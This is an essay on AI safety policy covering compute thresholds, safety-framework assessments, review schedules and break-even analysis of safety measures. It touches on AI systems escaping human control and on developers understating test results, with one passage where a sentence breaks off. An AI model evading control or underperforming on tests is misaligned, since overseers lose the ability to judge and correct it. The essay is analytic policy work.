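The relationship between training compute and capability has weakened. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and more capable model. OpenAI had got more out of the last stage of training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. A legal compute threshold between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. This is only one case, and Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary. Both models were also probably above the EU's threshold.

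Models can also improve by using more computation when they run. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes several attempts and picks the best, can do much better than the same model answering immediately. A threshold on training compute does not count this computation. Two models with identical training compute can therefore differ greatly in what users can do with them, and a user with a large budget can get better performance from a model than the developer did in testing.

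As Helen Toner pointed out, the compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. If it halves every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 passed would take a tenth of that by early 2029. A developer could then build such a model well below California's compute threshold and have no obligations under the law for that model.

Whether that matters depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall over time to keep catching models that have it. If it comes from new abilities in the most advanced models, the threshold can stay where it is, or even rise, and still work, because the leading developers will keep using more compute.

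If a dangerous model falls below a threshold, its developer has no duty to file anything, and without a filing the regulator can't tell whether such a model exists. Developers of harmless models above the threshold, however, have to pay for compliance and will complain. Legislators will therefore tend to hear that the threshold is too low, even when it is too high. Any estimate of how strong this pressure has been in practice would be a guess, but the pressure would push thresholds up, which makes their failures harder to detect.

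There is still a good case for thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until the model is at least partly trained. Compute is also harder to disguise than a test score, which a developer can lower by not trying hard to draw out the model's abilities. And a threshold spares universities and small companies an expensive assessment and lets the few available evaluators concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous.

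A filter of this kind only has to select models for closer assessment. If it selects a harmless model, the result is one unnecessary assessment. The greater weakness is that it can miss models below the threshold, so there needs to be another way to include them. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and can consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. Developers of models above the threshold can argue that the designation shouldn't apply to them.

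The two laws also differ in how they can be updated. The Commission can change the EU's figure fairly quickly through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. It is supposed to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology, but the provision sets no date for checking whether a change is needed. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend by the start of 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions need changing, but only the legislature can change them, and it has no deadline for doing so.

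The formula for random failures fits compute thresholds badly because they become outdated gradually. The gradual change makes it easier to choose when to review them. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year and legislators will tolerate a threshold that is off by a factor of two, they need to revise it every year. After five years without a revision, it would be off by a factor of 32.

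### Writing assumptions down and watching them

People can't check an assumption that nobody has stated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company sets out the assumptions behind its safeguards against losing control of an AI system. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on this criterion, and a score of 10 per cent means the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50 per cent, for recognising that such safeguards rest on assumptions, for example about how a model is inclined to behave, but it didn't list the assumptions behind particular safeguards.

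The result covers only one kind of safeguard. Some of the documents have also changed, and the assessment used Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite. The assessment covered only what companies put in these documents, so some may keep better records privately. But an unpublished list of assumptions doesn't help a legislator or a customer who wants to know when to stop relying on the safeguard.

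James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to address this problem, originally for the US Army. Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. They then pick out those that are load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change substantially if they failed, and those that are vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail during the life of the plan. For assumptions that are both, the planners choose signposts, events or measurements that would show the assumption failing. They also look for ways to make failure less likely and to prepare for it.

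For a compute threshold, the load-bearing and vulnerable assumption is that no model below the threshold is as dangerous as those above it. A signpost that this assumption has failed could be a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations that matches, on a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities, the models the law covered when it passed. Somebody would have to run those tests on smaller models, which the law otherwise gives developers no reason to do. To prepare for failure, lawmakers could give the regulator a power to designate models, like the Commission's.

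Companies do little of this now. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring changes in risk outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled or the cost of getting dangerous help from a model falling. Six scored 10 per cent or less on checking whether safeguards still work, and the frameworks were weaker on this than on checking what models can do. A company that follows such a framework may notice that a model has become more dangerous without noticing that its safeguards have stopped working.

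A signpost helps only if someone keeps watching it and has to respond. Mengesha warns that without steady funding and skilled staff, live indicators decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. He suggests that companies could post bonds and forfeit them if they fail to act when one of their own triggers is met. The bonds would give companies a reason to respond, but also to choose triggers that are unlikely to be met.

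### Drills and expiry dates

Drills can reveal failures that no document would. An industrial safety system fails if its sensor, controller or valve fails, so engineers assess all the parts together. An AI company's promise to withdraw a dangerous model similarly depends on an evaluator finding the danger, a manager deciding to act and engineers shutting off access. If each step works nine times in ten and they fail independently, all three work only about 73 per cent of the time. A company could test the process by sending a realistic but false report of a dangerous result through the usual channels and timing how long it takes before someone is ready to cut off access.

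Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA their highest score for emergency procedures, 75 per cent, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Few other frameworks come close. But a drill can succeed even if the procedure would fail in a real emergency, because managers who respond promptly to an exercise may hesitate when a real shutdown would mean giving up a product launch.

Reviews need a trigger as well as a date, because AI can change a lot between scheduled reviews. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Anthropic's earlier policy also called for evaluations both at fixed intervals and after increases in compute. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10 per cent or less on how often evaluations take place.

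Expiry dates go further because they take effect even if everyone forgets the review. Hauge and colleagues point out that the same fault can be dangerous or safe depending on the design. If a valve needs hydraulic pressure to close, losing the pressure leaves the plant unprotected. If it needs pressure to stay open, the same loss shuts the plant down, and the operators find out immediately.

Policymakers face an equivalent choice between letting safety laws expire and letting permissions expire. When a safety law expires, its protection ends, although everyone can at least see that it has ended. If a permission expires instead, the risky activity has to stop until somebody renews it. For example, a developer's clearance to use a new model on its own servers could lapse after six months unless a fresh evaluation supports it. If everyone forgets the evaluation, the developer will complain that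 day because its work has to stop.

Legislators could use a similar device for compute thresholds. They could write the law so that the threshold halves on a set date unless they vote to keep it, rather than letting the whole law expire. Companies that the lower threshold would cover would then have a strong reason to present evidence that the old one still works. At present, anyone who suspects that a threshold no longer works has to prove it, and may not have access to the models they would need to do so.

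### What frequent review costs

Most checks find nothing wrong. At a failure rate of 0.3 a year, about 93 per cent of quarterly checks would find no failure. Industrial parts fail far less often. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component passes its annual test about 56 times before the first failure. A manager looking for savings could easily conclude that such tests waste money.

Infrequent checks are sometimes justified, because each increase in frequency gains less protection than the last. Moving from a check every two years to one every year adds one check every two years and reduces the share of time unprotected by about 11 percentage points. Moving from quarterly checks to one every six weeks adds four checks a year and reduces it by less than two points. In AI safety, those four checks would take time from evaluators who already have too little for each new model. Whether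 they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a month of lost protection would do.

Realistic checks can also be dangerous. Gabriel and colleagues note that engineers often can't provoke a real disturbance in a working plant to see whether the safety system responds, because the disturbance could cause an accident. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, where a gentler test would have been safer but would have revealed less.

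Mengesha points out that a trigger that goes off too easily loses credibility and creates pressure to relax the standard, while one that is too insensitive lets harm build up unnoticed. Permissions that expire would produce false alarms by design, because some would lapse while the activity was still safe. If that happened often, officials might start renewing permissions without reviewing them, and the expiry date would also stop working without anybody noticing.

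Companies can also use any review to weaken a measure that still works. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, and there may have been good technical reasons. But outsiders can't tell whether a change corrects a measure or weakens it unless companies publish a record of each change and the reason for it.

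## Pricing both kinds of failure

In the invented example, Measure A scored 0 if its assumption failed. That score left out the people who relied on A, the laws that became less likely because of it, and the time before anyone noticed it had stopped working. Counting these changes which measure is best.

### Building the formula

The first case is a measure that either works or does nothing. Let p be the probability that its assumption holds, and B the amount of harm it averts if so (B is unrelated to Measure B). The measure's expected value is pB, which is 10p for Measure A.

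A failed measure can also do damage:

- R is the harm people suffer because they rely on protection they don't have.
- D is the value of other people's measures that it crowds out.
- H is the direct harm from a reversal, which is zero if the measure merely collapses.

If nobody notices the failure, the expected value is pB + (1 − p)(−R − D − H). If somebody does notice, the damage stops and the budget moves to the best alternative, which would avert V units over the whole period. Let d be the share of the period before that happens. Then:

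expected value = pB + (1 − p)[d(−R − D − H) + (1 − d)V]

The funder should compare the result with V, because it could have funded the best alternative from the start.

People also take more risks when a working measure protects them, and such a measure can crowd out a law too. B therefore has to be the benefit left after subtracting those effects.

The exposure model gives a value for R. Suppose a threat would cause 40 units of harm with no measure in place, and people expose themselves to 5 per cent more of it because they trust A. If A gives no protection, R is 5 per cent of 40, or 2. If A also makes a law 10 percentage points less likely, and the law would prevent 30 units of harm, D is 10 per cent of 30, or 3.

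D can also arise within research. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an alignment project that gets people excited, so they try its technique instead of another one. If the technique fails and the other would have worked, the project has done tremendous harm.

### The example with side effects

Suppose R is 2 and D is 3 for Measures A and B, and that Measure B also does 6 units of direct harm (H) when it reverses. Measure C, the best alternative, still averts 4 units of harm whatever happens.

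| Measure | If the assumption holds | If it fails and nobody notices (d = 1) | If it fails and somebody notices halfway (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| B | 12 | −11 | −3.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If nobody notices the failure, A's expected value is 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. That exceeds C's 4 units only when p is above 0.6, up from 0.4 before. Someone who gives the assumption an even chance would have chosen A on the old figures but should now choose C. The break-even probability between A and Measure B stays at 0.75, because both lose the same 5 units to side effects.

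The minimax regret rule also switches from A to C. The largest regrets are now 9 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C. The margin between A and C is only one unit, so a slightly smaller estimate of R or D would switch the choice back to A.

Detecting the failure halfway through reverses most of this. A's break-even against C falls to 0.43, close to its original value, and A is again the minimax-regret choice. Measure B benefits even more from early detection because its failure would otherwise do more damage. It now beats A when p is above 0.6.

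| Case | C is best when p is | A is best when p is | Measure B is best when p is | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | above 0.75 | A |
| Side effects for A and B, failure unnoticed | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.75 | above 0.75 | C |
| Side effects for A and B, failure noticed halfway | below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.60 | above 0.60 | A |
| Side effects for A only, failure unnoticed | below 0.56 | never | above 0.56 | C |

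The last row could describe a world where people trust Measure A because it seems harmless but are too wary of Measure B to rely on it. Measure A then does almost as badly as Measure B when the assumption fails (−5 versus −6) and worse when the assumption holds, so Measure A is never the best choice.

Detection can have the same effect. If people notice Measure B's failure halfway through but never notice A's, Measure B gives −3.5 and A gives −5. Measure B then beats A in both scenarios, even though it fails the no-harm test. This holds as long as people notice the reversal within the first 60 per cent of the period and can stop the damage.

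These results also assume that C has no side effects of its own. If C crowded out the same law and lost 3 units as a result, it would avert only 1 unit overall, and A's break-even against it would return to 0.4 even if nobody noticed A's failure. An analyst who looks for side effects only in the measure they already dislike will bias the comparison against it.

The halfway figures depend on some of A's budget being left when the failure is noticed. If the whole budget goes on a building in the first month, noticing the failure still stops the false reassurance and the crowding out, but there is nothing left to spend on C, and A's break-even is 0.52 instead of 0.43.

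### Counting the alternative once

The comparison already includes C's value as the 4 units that A has to beat. Also subtracting 4 units from A's score when it fails, as an opportunity cost, counts the same loss twice and makes A seem to need a probability above 0.68. The term (1 − d)V in the formula is what the budget achieves after the switch, so it doesn't count the loss again.

Another correct method is to score everything relative to C. If nobody notices a failure, A gains 6 units over C when the assumption holds and falls 9 units short when it fails. This leads to a simpler version of the calculation:

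break-even probability = L / (L + G)

Here G is the measure's gain over the alternative if the assumption holds, and L is its shortfall if the assumption fails. For A, the result is 9 / (9 + 6), or 0.6 again. L equals d(V + R + D + H), which contains V only once.

For the same reason, D should leave out anything that A's own budget would otherwise have paid for, since V already includes it.

### How governments use break-even analysis

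American agencies often have to show that a regulation's benefits justify its costs when they can't put a number on the benefits. They ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, and then whether benefits that large are plausible. Sunstein (2014), a Harvard law professor who headed the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, describes this approach in *The Limits of Quantification*.

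One of his examples is a rule to prevent rape in prisons, at a cost of $470 million a year. The agency doesn't know how many rapes the rule would prevent. If it values each rape prevented at $500,000, the rule breaks even at 940 a year. At least 160,000 occur each year, so the rule has to prevent only about 0.6 per cent of them, and the agency can be fairly confident that it will without an exact forecast.

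A rule to make a financial crisis less likely is harder to assess. Suppose it costs $600 million a year. A crisis would cost so much more that even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify the rule, but it is difficult to show that the rule achieves one. Sunstein concedes that critics may see break-even analysis as little more than a hunch when nobody can set an upper or lower bound on the benefits. He suggests looking for comparable cases where someone has already estimated a value. If there are none, the agency should state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost, which he calls a conditional justification.

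Most AI safety measures look more like the financial rule than the prison one. A could be justified conditionally, as worth funding if its assumption has more than a 60 per cent chance of holding, or more than 43 per cent if somebody would notice a failure halfway through. Officials who disagree with the decision would then know which figure to challenge.

Some of the inputs will have to come from expert judgment. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts because nobody knew how effective various legal and policy measures would be. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel typically answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the answers between rounds. Such a panel could estimate p, R and D separately. A single score for how promising a measure is would not show whether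 two experts disagree about the threat or about how people would respond to the measure.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using numbers like these in policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) discusses a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong record of predicting other events put it at 0.38 per cent. Estimates near the top of the experts' range were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the forecasters' range.

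Past accuracy doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability and a rival who is just as good but never gives an answer below 1 per cent. They calculate that reliably telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The rival could therefore overstate every risk below 1 per cent without anyone detecting it from their record.

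The p in the formula is usually a different kind of number, the chance that a particular condition will hold while a measure is in use. An example is the chance that a certain test will still be difficult for leading models next year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a record of predicting them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that such records make forecasters accountable. That argument is good for forecasts of whether a test will soon become too easy, but weak for forecasts of human extinction. The break-evens in the example are also between 0.4 and 0.75, where scoring rules work much better than for tiny probabilities.

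But the objection still applies to the size of the benefit. If A helps only against an AI system that escapes human control, the harm A averts depends on how likely escape is. An analyst has to include that likelihood in either p or B.

Even then, the exact probability may not matter. The well-informed people Rob Wiblin describes put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent. Suppose A works only if such a loss of control is coming. With the original payoffs, the break-even is 40 per cent, so people at the two ends of that range would disagree about whether to fund A. Including the side effects raises the break-even to 60 per cent, so everyone in the range should choose C.

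Some decisions don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make its AI more capable. To do more safety research, it has to take computing power from one of the other two uses. In the baseline case, the company loses less by taking it from customers if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of its computing power once its AI reaches the most advanced level in the model. Otherwise, it loses less by taking it from capability research. That threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent or 5 per cent.

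The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra computing power loses its value to customers. Under one assumption it falls to 42.9 per cent, and under another it rises far above 100 per cent, so slowing research is always cheaper. Gan's figures describe an invented scenario and don't establish what a real company should do. They do show that people can argue about the chance of catastrophe when their decision depends on something else.

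Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, because that claim is a judgment about probability even without a number. They put the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions, which supports a higher break-even for a licence than for a research grant, but someone still has to judge whether the licence meets it.

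### When the direction of an effect is unclear

*Quotes*, compiled by DiGiovanni, raises a more radical objection. If nobody can weigh backfire effects without an arbitrary judgment, any single figure for R, D or H is arbitrary. Even a project with none of the known drawbacks may have undiscovered ones.

One response is to use ranges, and to count one measure as better than another only if it does better for every combination of values in those ranges. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. A's combined side effects, R + D, could be anywhere from 12 units of harm to 3 units of benefit, with the benefit possible because A might make a law more likely. If nobody notices a failure, A beats C by 4.6 units at one extreme and loses to it by 5 at the other. Neither measure counts as better by this test, so the analysis gives no reason to choose between them.

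Break-even values can show how much of that uncertainty matters. If everyone agrees that p is at least 0.8, A's side effects would have to exceed 20 units, twice its benefit, for C to be the better choice. An analyst who can't tell whether the side effects are 2 units or 10 may still be confident that they are below 20.

This works only if there is a limit on how large the undiscovered effects could be. A programme to find faults in customer-service chatbots over the next five years probably has such a limit. A programme judged by its effect on the whole long-term future doesn't, because a small influence on who controls advanced AI could outweigh everything in the table. For such goals, the formula doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection. But his objection applies to C and to doing nothing as much as to A, so it isn't a reason to keep the money.

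Using regret makes p unnecessary, but it still requires a list of scenarios and the sizes of the gains and losses, so it does not avoid the difficulty either. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the events that matter in advanced AI. It proposes that some people first write detailed scenarios and others then assign losses and probabilities to them, which at least separates imagining a failure from deciding how seriously to take it.

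Regret can be very informative when the set of possibilities is limited. Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for a fixed division of computing power that a regulator could commit to without knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the division with the smallest maximum regret does almost as well as the best choice for a regulator who knows the true version. At the baseline budget, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher.

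A choice with low regret can still carry high risk if none of the options is very good. Even when Gan's regulator knows how safety research works, the best fixed division in the baseline case only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 58 per cent.

### What is worth finding out

Finding out whether an assumption holds has value if the answer could change the decision. A funder that could find out before spending anything would choose Measure B if the assumption holds and Measure C if it fails, so its expected value would be 12p + 4(1 − p). The gain from knowing is that figure minus the best expected value available without knowing. The following figures assume that the side effects above occur and that nobody notices a failure.

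| Probability that the assumption holds | Best choice without knowing | Expected value without knowing | Expected value with the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | C | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | A or C | 4 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | A or B | 6.25 | 10 | 3.75 |
| 0.95 | B | 10.85 | 11.6 | 0.75 |

A perfect answer is worth most at 0.6, where A and C are equally good. The gain there is 4.8 units, more than C would avert with the entire budget. If results shrink in proportion to the money left, the funder could spend just over half the budget on that answer and still do better than without it. At 0.1 or 0.95, the funder already has a good idea what to do, so an expensive study would mostly be a waste.

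Real studies can be wrong, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time would be worth about 2.6 units at 0.6, just over half the value of a perfect answer. Studies also take time. If a perfect answer arrives halfway through the period and the funder pays for C in the meantime, the expected value is 6.4, still better than committing to A or C at the start.

A regulator can easily study the wrong question. In Gan's model, two of the unknowns are whether safety research is productive and whether it also makes AI more capable. In one baseline case, the regulator's largest regret is 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research is productive leaves that figure unchanged. Learning whether it also makes AI more capable cuts the figure to zero, because this affects how much safety research the regulator can support. A regulator might well have tried to answer the productivity question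 first, because it sounds more important.

A partial answer may be enough. In a companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a regulator wants to promise both a limit on risk and a date by which development will finish. It can keep both promises without knowing exactly how productive safety research is, if it can rule out productivity below 0.69 on the paper's scale. Customers would then receive 13 per cent less over five years than they otherwise would have. Similarly, someone choosing between A and C only has to find out whether p is above 0.6.

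In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should count the evidence a policy produces as one of its effects. They note, for example, that there is very little research on how criminals and other attackers use AI. In the formula, a measure that reveals its own failure has a lower d. If a measure also produces evidence about other assumptions, its score should include that benefit even if the measure collapses. For example, incident reports might help a government choose its next policy even if they prevent no accidents.

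### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula assumes that damage stops when someone notices it. If the damage would continue anyway, as with a dangerous open model, the analyst should count H in full, however early the failure is noticed. For Measure B, this changes the result of a failure noticed halfway from −3.5 to −6.5 and raises the break-even against A from 0.6 back to 0.75.

The loss may also continue beyond the period in the calculation. Suppose Measure B's reversal would also stop C from averting 4 units in each of ten later periods. H then rises from 6 to 46, and B beats A only if p is above 0.96, even though the two measures looked similar in the original table. A large, lasting harm can therefore rule out a measure in practice without a special rule against harm.

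Permanent harm also reduces the value of learning later. A funder who starts with C can switch to Measure B if a study shows that the assumption holds, but one who starts with an irreversible version of Measure B may learn too late that the assumption has failed. This is a reason to wait if an answer is likely soon and the danger is not immediate. If a catastrophe could come before the answer, waiting may also do permanent harm.

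International law has a principle for such decisions. The Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, doesn't let states use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). For catastrophic risks, Sunstein similarly favours finding the cheapest way to achieve a goal over a full comparison of costs and benefits, which means regulators don't have to put a price on the catastrophe.

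They still need to know whether the measure works, because a measure that has collapsed isn't cost-effective, however cheap it is. The principle is a reply to people who want proof of the danger before acting. It is little help in choosing between A and C when both are meant to address the danger and only one depends on a doubtful assumption.

### When to fund a long shot

A measure that will probably collapse can still be the right choice if it averts enough harm when it works. Suppose an assumption has only a 10 per cent chance of holding. To beat C's 4 units, a measure based on that assumption has to avert more than 40 when it works, if it has no side effects. With A's side effects and no detection, it has to avert more than 85.

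Research on controlling superintelligent AI could be a bet of this kind for someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely. The economist Charles Jones uses the values that governments already place on human life to conclude that even a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). This supports spending a lot on the problem, but whether a particular project deserves the money depends on how much of the risk it would remove.

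Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. If the possible benefit is large enough, almost any probability of success can justify the measure. A measure that averts 10,000 units when it works beats C if its assumption has at least about a 1 in 1,100 chance of holding. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on probabilities that small, so advocates could justify nearly anything by describing a terrible enough disaster.

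Part of the answer is to apply the same stakes to every payoff. If the survival of humanity makes A's benefit a thousand times larger, it may do the same to C's benefit and to the harm from relying on A or crowding out a better law. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number leaves the break-even probability unchanged. High stakes favour A only if it would do much more good than C in the disaster without risking much more harm.

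Funders can also reduce the potential losses from a long shot. If they say openly that the project will probably fail, fewer people will rely on it and R falls. If they fund it in stages and set a date for abandoning it, d falls. If other funders already pay for most of the work that helps in every scenario, another grant for that work may achieve less, which reduces V. A small foundation might therefore be right to fund a project that would be a bad choice for a government's whole safety budget.

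### Questions for any safety measure

An analyst may not be able to put a figure on every term, but should be able to answer these questions about any proposed measure:

1. What has to be true for the measure to work, and for how long? The answer should be specific enough for someone to recognise when it stops being true.
2. If that assumption fails, does the measure lose some of its effect, lose all of it or start doing harm? Who suffers the harm?
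3. What else could the same money, people or legislative time achieve, and does that alternative depend on the same assumption?
4. Who will take more risk because the measure exists? The people who decide when to release a model matter more here than the general public.
5. Which laws or other safety measures will it make less likely, and which will it make more likely?
6. How would anyone discover that it had failed, and how long would it take to move the resources elsewhere? Which losses would continue afterwards?
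7. How likely does the assumption have to be before the measure beats the alternative? If informed people's estimates fall on both sides of that figure, what would each side have to learn to change its mind?
8. Which uncertain figure would change the decision, and can someone find it out before the money is spent or the harm becomes permanent?
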